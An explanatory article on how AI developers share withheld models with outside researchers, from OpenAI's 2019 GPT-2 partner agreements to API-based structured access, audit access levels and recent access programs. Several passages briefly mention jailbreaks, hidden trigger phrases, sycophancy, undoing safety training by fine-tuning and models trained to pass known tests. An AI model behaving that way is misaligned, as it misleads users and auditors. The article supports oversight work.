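# Model-sharing agreements for researcher access to withheld AI models

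## What OpenAI's 2019 agreement with its GPT-2 partners said

A model-sharing agreement is a contract that lets a named outside party use, under set conditions, an AI model that its developer has not released to the public. Developers use these contracts when they think open publication is too risky but still want outsiders to study the model. In an early case in 2019, OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 but gave a few research groups early access to them.

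GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, so it can continue an opening sentence that a user gives it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. In its February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI reported samples that stayed coherent for a page or more, along with lapses such as fires burning under water. On subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. This was a large step in early 2019, when most programs could not stay coherent for that long.

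OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It conceded in the same post that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

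Some OpenAI staff also wanted to change publication habits before much stronger models arrived. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who called the decision partly "a symbolic thing". So it seems fair to judge the GPT-2 arrangements as a trial run as well as a defense against GPT-2 itself, which few people now regard as dangerous.

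### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI chose a staged release, which means publishing versions of a model one after another, smallest or least risky first, and studying the effects in between. GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights). OpenAI released the 124 million version in February 2019, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. Early documents list the first three as 117, 345 and 762 million because OpenAI had miscounted.

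Delaying a model's release is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime. In May, OpenAI therefore paired staged release with what it called partnership-based sharing, which would give selected groups the two largest versions before the public. Everyone else got a dataset of roughly 250,000 output samples for each model and setting. This was enough for some statistical work on detection or bias, but it didn't let researchers test the models on new prompts.

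### The terms

OpenAI published its legal agreement in August 2019 so that other organizations could start their own sharing schemes. This account is based on the summary in an appendix to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), not on the full template. The report, which is OpenAI's review of the GPT-2 release, calls the contract a "Software Access Agreement".

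| Term | What it provided | What it guarded against |
|---|---|---|
| License | A free, non-exclusive right to use the model for internal research on language processing. The partner could not transfer or sublicense it. | Copies passing from the partner to people OpenAI had never met |
| Approved uses | A list of permitted uses, drawn up separately for each partner. No commercial use and no sharing with third parties. | A study of misuse drifting into some other project, or into a product |
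| Reporting | Feedback on the model, an update every four weeks and a written report at the end | OpenAI deciding on the next release without knowing what partners had found |
| Publication | The partner sent OpenAI any manuscript at least 30 days before submission. OpenAI could withhold approval only on safety grounds. | A paper that would teach readers to misuse the model; for the partner, a veto on results that were merely embarrassing |
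| Liability | A cap on what OpenAI could owe the partner, and none on what the partner could owe OpenAI | OpenAI paying for the partner's mistakes |
| Termination | Automatic end when the evaluation period closed, or sooner after a serious breach that the partner failed to fix. Either side could also give notice. | A partner keeping an unreleased model indefinitely |

The license and the list of approved uses are the agreement's main means of containing the model. By contrast, the license on the small public version of GPT-2 let people do nearly anything with it and added a request to "use GPT-2 responsibly". Shevlane doubts that this request created any enforceable duty and knows of no attempt to enforce it. Under the partner agreement, OpenAI at least knew who the other party was and what it had promised to do.

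The reporting requirement tied the agreement to OpenAI's release schedule. Releases were roughly three months apart, so reporting every four weeks gave OpenAI about three updates from a partner before each decision. A journal article would have arrived far too late to inform that decision.

The publication term is a compromise. Academics usually expect to publish whatever they find, while a developer with an unrestricted veto could suppress an unflattering paper. OpenAI kept a veto but limited the grounds for using it. OpenAI still decided what counted as a safety risk, which left it considerable discretion over papers about the risks of its own model.

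The liability terms, by contrast, favored OpenAI. That was understandable, since the partner held the sensitive model on computers OpenAI didn't control. A university lawyer would probably still have objected to the terms.

All six terms depended heavily on the partner's honesty and competence. None of them gave OpenAI a way to monitor copies of the weights on other people's machines. If a graduate student had copied the file to a laptop, OpenAI could have learned of it only from the partner.

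### Four partners and their questions

OpenAI named four partners in August:

- Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation takes people in.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, through its Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, looked at how terrorists and extremists might misuse GPT-2 online.
- The University of Oregon worked on "bias probes", tests for prejudice in the model's output.
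- The University of Texas at Austin asked whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning (further training on new data, which changes how a model behaves), and whether a detector for one language model would work on another.

OpenAI's partners did not all receive the same thing. Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI signed the non-commercial agreement with a partner "and/or" provided a secure sampling interface, through which researchers could request text from the larger models without holding the weights. Some partners therefore had the contract, some had the interface and some had both, so "the GPT-2 agreement" covers only part of what OpenAI arranged that year. The type of access also strongly affects what kind of research a partner can do.

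OpenAI deliberately included partners working on social questions, who made up half the group. An OpenAI policy employee told Shevlane that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how somebody might use such a model to topple a government in East Africa. OpenAI wanted disinformation specialists to address that kind of question.

### What the Cornell and Middlebury studies found

Cornell's work had the clearest effect on the release. In a first study, published in the magazine Foreign Affairs, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles written by GPT-2 and real articles from the New York Times. In one group, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. A person had selected some of GPT-2's better articles to imitate a disinformation operation. OpenAI wrote in August that results like this made it "generally more cautious about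 releasing language models".

The Cornell team then compared model sizes, with 200 respondents for each model. Respondents' answers produced a credibility score out of 10:

| Version of GPT-2 | Credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models' scores was not statistically significant. Since the 774-million-parameter version was already public, OpenAI reasoned in November that the full model would add little. It said the scores made it "more inclined" to release the full model.

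This is a sensible use of the evidence, but it has limits. A non-significant difference between two groups of 200 does not rule out a small real difference. Readers' trust is also only one part of the risk. A propagandist cares about how many attempts it takes to get a usable article, and OpenAI itself had said in May that the 355-million-parameter version fell short of the largest in how easily it could generate coherent text.

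More generally, comparing each stage only with the one before doesn't show whether the total increase is acceptable. The step from 355 to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65, and the last step raised it by only 0.19. A developer who considered only the last step would see a small increase, but by November most of the total increase had already happened.

By contrast, Middlebury researchers found that versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on material from four extremist ideologies could produce synthetic propaganda. They also found that a detector was less accurate on text from fine-tuned models, although OpenAI noted that automated methods could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The sample was small, so the study is better evidence that such misuse was possible than that it would work on real audiences.

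OpenAI released the full model anyway. Anyone could already fine-tune the three smaller versions, and the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The partners from Oregon and Texas do not appear in the November findings. The post relies on OpenAI's own work for bias and detection, including a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI considered that rate too low for the detector to be used on its own.

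The partnerships informed the release decision, and by OpenAI's account one of them swayed it. That is an achievement for a scheme that was about six months old. It is harder to say whether a bad result could have stopped the release. OpenAI wrote in August that a partner's findings might change its plans, but no partner's findings tested this.

### People who had signed nothing

The agreement bound only the partners who signed it. The groups that had replicated GPT-2 were best placed to undo the staged release, and they had not signed. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five of these groups.

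Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, was one of the first to go public. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a post from June 2019, he said that he would release his own 1.5 billion parameter model on July 1 unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI staff called him to explain their worries about disinformation, but only partly persuaded him. He told Shevlane that he changed his mind after talking to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the long-term dangers of AI. The researcher did not think GPT-2 itself was very harmful, but argued that the field needed a norm of caution before it built a model that was. Leahy did not release his model, which also turned out to be a good deal weaker than he had thought.

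In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their replication of GPT-2. It was the first freely downloadable model of roughly the same quality as the full GPT-2, and it came out about ten weeks before OpenAI's final release. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's delay relied on the model being difficult to replicate, and that it was not difficult. Salesforce followed in September with a 1.6 billion parameter model whose output users could steer more easily. The training dataset that Gokaslan and Cohen built for their project was still drawing close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral*.

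Money was a fairly weak barrier. Shevlane puts the computing cost of one such model at around $25,000 to $50,000, but Leahy and the Brown students paid none of it because Google gave them free time on its chips. Gokaslan's explanation was that papers on large models advertised Google's hardware. The Brown project used $500,000 worth of computing, though Gokaslan said most of it was wasted and thought a patient person could manage with under $10,000. The price has since fallen sharply. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gives about $20 for a model in GPT-2's class, though that figure fits the smallest version.

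Shevlane calls the withholding of GPT-2 a partial success, which delayed the point when a malicious actor could have downloaded a comparable model by about four to seven months. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs said they would not go beyond OpenAI's release schedule, and NVIDIA trained a larger model without publishing the weights. None of these companies was under contract, and they acted out of courtesy or fear of bad press. Their informal restraint probably contributed more to the delay than the agreement did, since it covered organizations that could build such a model themselves.

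Opinion at the time was similarly mixed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that staged release was not particularly useful for work that others could easily replicate, but that it might set a precedent. OpenAI emphasized the precedent in its November announcement, saying that although larger models were already out, it had finished the schedule to give the field a full test case. A senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final release.

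### Researchers left waiting

The replications happened partly because the partnership scheme was narrow. Shevlane found that the great majority of AI researchers had to wait for each public release like everyone else. Some were offended, especially because journalists had tried the model before they had.

Other researchers built their own models. A group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had asked to study GPT-2. According to Rowan Zellers, OpenAI offered them a demo of the second or third largest version, but not the weights or any way to change how the model selected words. They decided they could not do their research on those terms, and by late May they had trained a rival model called Grover, which specialized in fake news, along with models for detecting it. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 at first, but got no access at all.

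Zellers thought that withholding a model from researchers was the greater danger, because they would have no defenses ready when an adversary built one. Shevlane is skeptical of this as a general rule, because studying a harmful technology does not always reveal a defense against it. Even if Shevlane is right, the practical result still matters, because two teams that might have worked within OpenAI's scheme ended up outside it, and both put a full-size model online before OpenAI released its own.

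The Grover team at first withheld its largest model from the public, but Zellers sent the weights to researchers who emailed him. His only check was to search for the sender's name on Google. This took far less work per researcher than negotiating a contract, but it would have stopped almost nobody who was willing to lie.

### Why the approach did not generalize

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that there was "no standardizable model sharing approach", and named three difficulties: scalability, security and fairness.

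The clearest problem in the GPT-2 record is that the agreements were hard to scale. Each partner needed its own list of approved uses, and someone at OpenAI had to read the updates and review the manuscripts. That was feasible for four partners, but the papers at a single large machine learning conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organizations, according to an analysis by Khiem Pham, Duong Le and VinAI Research that Shevlane cites. There was also no way to vet a researcher once and reuse the result for later models or other developers.

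Sharing the weights with more partners increases the risk of a leak, and a single leak is enough to end the withholding for everyone. Giving researchers access through an interface avoids handing over the weights, but it rules out research that requires them.

Choosing who gets access raises a question of fairness, because early access to a famous model greatly helps academics publish papers and build their reputations. In 2019, OpenAI alone made that choice. Admitting more groups would have been fairer to people like the Brown students, but it would also have meant negotiating more contracts and, wherever partners needed the weights, protecting more copies.

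## Copies, interfaces and depth of access

A developer that wants outsiders to study a withheld model can send them the weights, or it can keep the weights on its own computers and let researchers use the model remotely. The difference is greatest when something goes wrong, because the developer can close a misused account, but nobody can recall weights that have been posted on a file-sharing site.

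### How the risk grows with each copy

Suppose each partner with a copy has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak among n partners is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 4% with 4 partners, as in 2019, and about 39% with 50. With 500, roughly the number of organizations behind the papers at that 2020 conference, a leak is almost certain.

The 1% is an assumption. If it were 0.1%, the total risk across 50 partners would be about 5%, so better security at each partner can help as much as having fewer partners.

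It is also doubtful that the partners' risks of a leak are independent. Several partners might keep their copies with the same cloud company, where one break-in would expose them all. For a given risk per partner, this lowers the chance of at least one leak, because the leaks tend to happen together. Other effects raise the risk. A leak is harder to trace to the person responsible in a large group, so each member has less fear of being caught. A developer that expands from 4 partners to 50 has probably also added some it knows less well.

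Leaks of this kind have happened. In August 2022, Stability AI gave the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to researchers who applied for them, for research use ahead of a general release. Copies circulated online before the release date. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite Stable Diffusion as an example of a leaked model. The damage was small because Stability AI was about to publish the weights anyway.

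Meta's language model LLaMA is a closer parallel to GPT-2. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights to researchers whose applications it had approved, under a license that allowed only noncommercial research. Although Meta had screened recipients and set terms, much as OpenAI had in 2019, the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the leak in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. They class it as "accidental exposure" and blame human and technical errors along with weak protections. The label seems slightly odd, since somebody had to upload the files.

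### Structured access and the GPT-3 API

The alternative to handing out copies is called structured access, a term from Shevlane's work after the GPT-2 release. *Structured access* (2022) describes developers who "facilitate controlled, arm's length interactions with their AI systems" instead of distributing them openly. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. With a license on downloadable weights, the developer attempts only to restrict use. Anyone who holds the weights can still retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything.

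OpenAI put structured access into practice in 2020 with GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's computers, and users sent it text and received its output through an interface called an API. OpenAI built the API to make money, and Shevlane thinks the company discovered almost by accident that it was also useful for controlling risks.

Offering GPT-3 through an API let OpenAI set rules for its use and enforce them. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* gives the example of a ban on using GPT-3 for targeted political advertising. OpenAI could monitor use, cut off people who broke the rules and require companies to get approval before they built GPT-3 into a product. It could also permit one application, refuse another and withdraw a permission if the results were bad, whereas with GPT-2 it had to make one irreversible decision for each size of the model, covering every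 possible use.

The API was useful for research even though it was a commercial product. Because OpenAI did not have to trust each researcher with a copy, it could give access to many more academics than it had for GPT-2. They used the API to test GPT-3 on high school mathematics, to measure how truthful its answers were and to document its bias against Muslims. OpenAI also learned about GPT-3 from outside users, even though they could see only its inputs and outputs. According to one of Shevlane's interviewees, these users got much better computer code out of the model than OpenAI's own researchers had.

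Shevlane also lists five ways in which the API was worse for research than a downloadable model:

- OpenAI set quotas on use. One researcher described a student having to work out which experiments she could afford on the largest model before her monthly quota reset.
- Researchers could not see the weights, or the activations, which are the values inside the model as it processes a particular input. Connor Leahy, who had once planned to release his own GPT-2, later studied activations in open models that he had helped to build. He found that the second-to-last layer carried the most information about meaning. Nobody could have done that work on GPT-3 through the API.
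- Researchers could eventually fine-tune GPT-3 on their own data, but they could make few other changes. If they suspected that a certain part of the model did a certain job, they could not alter that part to find out.
- OpenAI did not share the training data. When GPT-3 solved what looked like a new problem, researchers had no good way to check whether it had copied the answer from a web page.
- The API offered only finished models. Researchers could not compare versions from different points in training to see when an ability appeared.

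Shevlane does not think these limits are inherent in APIs, and some look fairly easy to relax. OpenAI could have served dozens of intermediate versions, or let researchers search the training data without downloading it. Quotas are partly there to limit costs. One academic group with free access briefly became the API's third-biggest customer. But quotas also make it harder to misuse a model at scale, or to copy it by training another model on its outputs. Internal access is the hardest case, because a developer that reveals too much about a model's internals is in effect giving away the weights.

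### Which research needs which access

One of Shevlane's interviewees argued that the API's limits mattered less in practice than in theory, because people who study the insides of models could still learn plenty from small, open ones. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) provides some evidence on this. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety, interviewed 12 researchers and worked out which kinds of access each area of research relied on.

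| Research area | A typical question | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What can the model do, and how often does it behave badly? | Many automated queries, preferably with fine-tuning. Explaining the behavior also takes information about the training data. |
| Alignment | Can further training make the model more honest or less toxic? | Fine-tuning, details of earlier training, and sets of related models to compare |
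| Robustness | Does the model hold up against unusual inputs or deliberate attacks? | Output probabilities, fine-tuning, and gradients, which show how changes to the weights would affect the model's performance |
| Interpretability | How does the model arrive at its answers? | The ability to read and change both weights and activations |

In the GPT-2 partnerships, Cornell needed only the model's output to show to readers, while Middlebury needed deeper access to fine-tune the model on extremist material.

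None of the 19 alignment papers in the sample used an API. The researchers worked on models that their own organizations had built or on open ones. Of the 18 papers by academics, 10 used only open models and 5 used only an API. The sample probably overrepresents company insiders, because Bucknall and Trager started with the publications of five AI organizations and added papers that cited those publications.

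A count of published papers also leaves out the projects that nobody could carry out. Seven of the interviewees, all mainly academics, said that access often decided which projects they took on. Several wanted to study abilities that appear only in the largest models, so they could not use small open models instead. Interpretability researchers were less constrained in 2023, because their methods were still too immature for the largest models. That partly supports Shevlane's interviewee, but the researchers expected internal access to become more important as the methods improved.

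Missing information caused problems even when researchers had adequate access to the model. One author explained a model's behavior by assuming that the developer had trained it on human feedback, but learned after publication that the developer had not, which made the explanation irrelevant. The developer could have prevented this mistake with one line of documentation.

Bucknall and Trager recommend separate "research APIs" with output probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models and better information about training. They also want developers to keep old versions available, because researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment once the developer has replaced the model.

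### Whether outputs are enough for an audit

Researchers describe depth of access in terms from software testing. With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs and sees only outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. White-box access is full access to the internals, including the ability to retrain the model. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, the documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

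"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" bases its argument mainly on the limits of what testing outputs can prove. Finding a harmful output proves that the model can fail, but finding none proves much less, because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If the model misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger phrase, ordinary tests will probably miss it.

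Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot treats conservatives and liberals differently. With outputs alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which it treats them alike. With access to the internals, the auditor could train a second program to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If the program fails, the chatbot probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't pander to them. This is much better evidence, although the auditor would have to check that the second program wasn't simply bad at guessing.

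White-box access also makes it easier to find inputs that break a model. An auditor with gradients can calculate which changes to an input will push the model toward failure, instead of guessing. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on two closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, by calculating them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

The other major gain is being able to fine-tune the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and researchers have undone the safety training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can't fine-tune the model may therefore miss what someone could do after stealing it, or what a paying customer could do if the developer sells fine-tuning.

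*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favorable view of black-box tests. It recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because it carries less risk than deeper access and works on any kind of model. It also describes the results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong, since a developer that knew the tests in advance could train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. But the paper leaves open when auditors need more than the minimum, so it is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say.

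### Deeper access without copies

One objection to white-box audits is that an auditor who can see everything might leak the model or the developer's trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tests without taking the weights away.

An API can run the auditor's own analysis on the model's internals and return the results. Developers can also give auditors a mock version of the model, so that they can write and debug their tests before the developer runs them on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's on-site inspections of nuclear facilities, for which it employs more than 300 experts.

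Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also suggest secure enclaves in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). An enclave is a protected area of a computer's hardware that can run a test on a model while hiding the weights from the auditor and, if necessary, the test from the developer. Enclaves still require all the parties to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues think that such privacy tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations.

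These methods reduce the risk but do not remove it. Some harmless-looking combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Casper and colleagues regard designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure API as an open research problem.

Ordinary queries also carry some risk. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used mass automated queries to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and train its own models on them. Closing an account does not undo this kind of copying. The technical replies look fairly convincing for a few supervised auditors, but they are weaker for hundreds of remote researchers, who are harder to watch and will make more varied requests.

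### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Depth of access became a regulatory question in July 2025, when the European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. The Code does not list what this includes, but it refers to the standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

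Charnock and colleagues try to make these standards concrete. They divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. They then propose three levels of access and match each to a standard in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training and the model's written reasoning | The model's standing instructions, its safety measures and an outline of its training data | Best practice |
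| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and control over how the model selects words | Adds a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests | The state of the art |
| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients and more flexible retraining | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More innovative |

AL1 and AL2 both give evaluators at least 20 business days of access, the period the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and AL3 gives them longer. Even AL1 allows much more than an ordinary customer gets, because evaluators can test the model with its safeguards switched off.

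Actual evaluations have often been far shorter. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behavior, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, though elsewhere in the paper they say one week. That is at most about a quarter of the 20 business days, and too short even for AL1.

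In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually don't have time to design new ones, repeat those that failed, or read extra documents. Longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. If the developer keeps changing the model during the evaluation, the evaluators may also end up testing a version rather different from the one the public gets.

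Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the Code based on their own interpretation, and they accept that others may read the Code differently. They consider AL2 clearly within reach for the leading companies. AL3 is more speculative because, they wrote, external evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

The vocabulary is not settled either. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of an event held in May, describes a field with no shared working definition of access, risk or safeguards. Listing the permitted operations in an agreement would therefore be safer than specifying only "grey-box access", which the two sides could interpret differently.

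### RUSI's access–risk matrix

In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues adopted the three access levels and asked what could go wrong with each kind of access. They use seven categories of risk:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden trigger
- jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards
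- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, such as a stolen password
- access persistence, in which an account stays open after the agreed period

In their matrix, Hurel and colleagues rate each of these risks as low, medium or high for the kinds of access where it applies. They rate sending queries as a medium risk for model theft, because a model can be copied through its outputs, and a high risk for jailbreaks. They rate reading a model's internals as a high risk for theft. They rate changing the internals as a high risk for manipulation and consider it the riskiest kind of access overall.

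A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the attack, and that the attack would be much harder without it. It does not mean that the attack is likely. A developer can use the matrix to choose protections, but not to calculate whether an evaluation is worth the risk.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. The ratings draw on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts, some from leading AI companies. Google supported the project, although the report states that the views in it are not necessarily Google's. Google develops closed models, so it has an interest in how people weigh the dangers of outside access. The report argues that evaluators need enough access to do their work, but the matrix covers the risks of granting access and not the risks of refusing it.

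The main advantage of an interface is that a developer can close an account at any time. Access persistence, the risk that a forgotten account stays open, weakens this advantage. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk as high for people who can change a model's internals, and they recommend logins that expire automatically.

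## Choosing who gets access

A developer can choose which outsiders get access to a withheld model by negotiating separately with each prospective partner, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It can also publish criteria and invite applications, or let somebody else choose, such as an independent board or a regulator. Companies now run very large application programs, but those cover models that are already on sale. For withheld models, developers have mostly chosen the recipients themselves.

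### Vetting researchers once

Case-by-case negotiation takes a lot of time, and some talks end without an agreement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes "extensive negotiation" and thanks prospective partners "regardless of whether we ended up partnering". It suggests that a developer could instead vet participants once and then give them several models under the same terms.

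The report briefly compares this to the sharing of genomic data. Genetic records can identify the people they came from, so repositories such as the US government's dbGaP require researchers to apply for access to many of them. A researcher describes the planned work, their institution agrees to standard terms, and a committee decides whether to grant access. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, a standards body, has since designed a digital "passport" that records a researcher's affiliation and approvals in a form that different repositories can check.

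AI developers could copy much of this. A university's identity, computer security and willingness to sign standard terms don't change much from one model to the next, but the risk of each project does. OpenAI's reasons for letting Middlebury fine-tune GPT-2 on extremist material would have little bearing on whether Middlebury should have a model that can break into computers. If one approval covered every model in the scheme, a mistaken approval would also give access to all of them. So it seems sensible to vet the people once and do a short check for each new model or project.

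### The GPT-3 academic program

While the GPT-3 API was in its test phase, users needed OpenAI's approval, and a program gave academics free access. According to Shevlane, the application form listed five research areas: fairness and representation, robustness, "model exploration" (finding out what the models could do), interdisciplinary research, and the potential for misuse. It also invited suggestions for others.

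An OpenAI interviewee told Shevlane that more than 15 universities had joined. Some of the senior academics were responsible for ten investigators on ten projects, and OpenAI let them choose much of the research. This greatly reduces the scaling problem, because OpenAI could vet one professor and let the professor vet the rest. It is less helpful for people who don't work for a well-connected professor.

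Personal contacts also helped. Shevlane saw a researcher complain on Twitter about having no access and then thank OpenAI's chief technology officer the next day for providing it. Shevlane got an account after asking someone at OpenAI for an interview.

In November 2021 OpenAI stopped requiring approval to use its API for research and personal use, although developers still needed approval before launching an application. Researchers also had to be in a supported country. In March 2022 there were 152 of these, not including China or Russia.

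### Programs for models already on sale

Free or cheaper use of a public model helps researchers who couldn't otherwise afford it, but not those who want to study a model the developer is withholding. Companies describe both subsidized use of public models and use of withheld ones as access for researchers, so it is worth checking which models a program covers.

OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announced free access for 10,000 researchers in summer 2026 and a plan to reach 100,000 through 2027. At launch, the researchers got the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI had already released. The program is meant for people who want to do science with AI, for example by analyzing genomes or writing grant applications, and few of them will be studying the model itself.

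Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a program whose purpose is closer to that of the GPT-2 partnerships. Its External Researcher Access Program offers free API credits for work on AI safety and alignment, but in 2025 Anthropic described it as covering the "standard model suite". Anthropic also said it could not extend access to "any nonpublic or experimental models" through such a high-volume program. This is a fair reason, because a program that admits many people at low cost can't scrutinize each of them as closely as a withheld model requires.

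Developers sometimes give researchers access to models they withhold from the public. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* mentions that the company gave Claude to some safety researchers in 2022, before it went on sale. It did so "in select cases", which raises the question of how it chose them.

The programs also differ in how they treat researchers with few resources. The 2019 report warned that private model sharing should not "excessively harm" people with limited computing power. OpenAI encourages early-stage researchers to apply to its separate API credit program and is especially interested in those with little money or institutional support. ChatGPT for Academic Researchers does nearly the opposite by requiring applicants to belong to a selected degree-granting institution with a high level of research activity. Each applicant may invite four collaborators, who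 must come from the same institution.

Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a lab plan that only a principal investigator, the head of a research group, can register for and then add the rest of the lab to. Any researcher can apply separately for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Companies presumably use affiliation and job title because they are easy to check. But Connor Leahy was an undergraduate when he built his version of GPT-2, and he would probably have needed a professor's help to join either OpenAI's academic program or Anthropic's lab plan.

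### Who got Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Most of the launch partners were large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), and the others were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation.

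The partners' job was to find and fix weaknesses in their own software and in open-source software, partly by simulating attacks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI's partners at Cornell and Middlebury studied GPT-2 in 2019 to find out how dangerous it was, whereas the Glasswing partners used Mythos because Anthropic had already decided that it was dangerous.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Every new partner also had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

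The criterion makes sense for defending software, though it favors large organizations. Outsiders can't easily check how Anthropic applied it, because the company declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic may have had a good reason, since a public list would show attackers whose accounts to steal. The total was now about 200 groups, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

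In October, Anthropic opened a larger application scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Security teams can apply for one of three tiers, which cover Mythos 5.1, two less restricted Claude models and new models as they are released. This resembles the 2019 idea of vetting participants once for several models. Biologists have a parallel scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program.

Vetted users now get a public model with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Neither scheme is a clear fit for safety researchers, although Anthropic listed "safety testers" among its priorities for expansion in June.

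### The argument for model access parity

*Model access for third-parties*, an online essay from about June 2026, argues that outside safety researchers should be able to use roughly the same models as a lab's own staff. It calls this "model access parity". The argument runs as follows:

1. Labs will have better models than the public does. The author guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones.
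2. The same lag will hurt outsiders more as AI progress speeds up. If AI's boost to research grew at a constant percentage rate, a three-month lag would always cost outsiders the same proportion of it. If the growth rate itself rises, the proportion gets worse.
3. Outsiders would do a lot of good with better access. Philanthropists could pay for billions of dollars' worth of AI labor on safety, and the author thinks parity might be worth more than a tenfold increase in outside organizations' staff.
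4. Outsiders were not far from parity, but they could soon lose it. Early precedents tend to stick, so they should push for it now.

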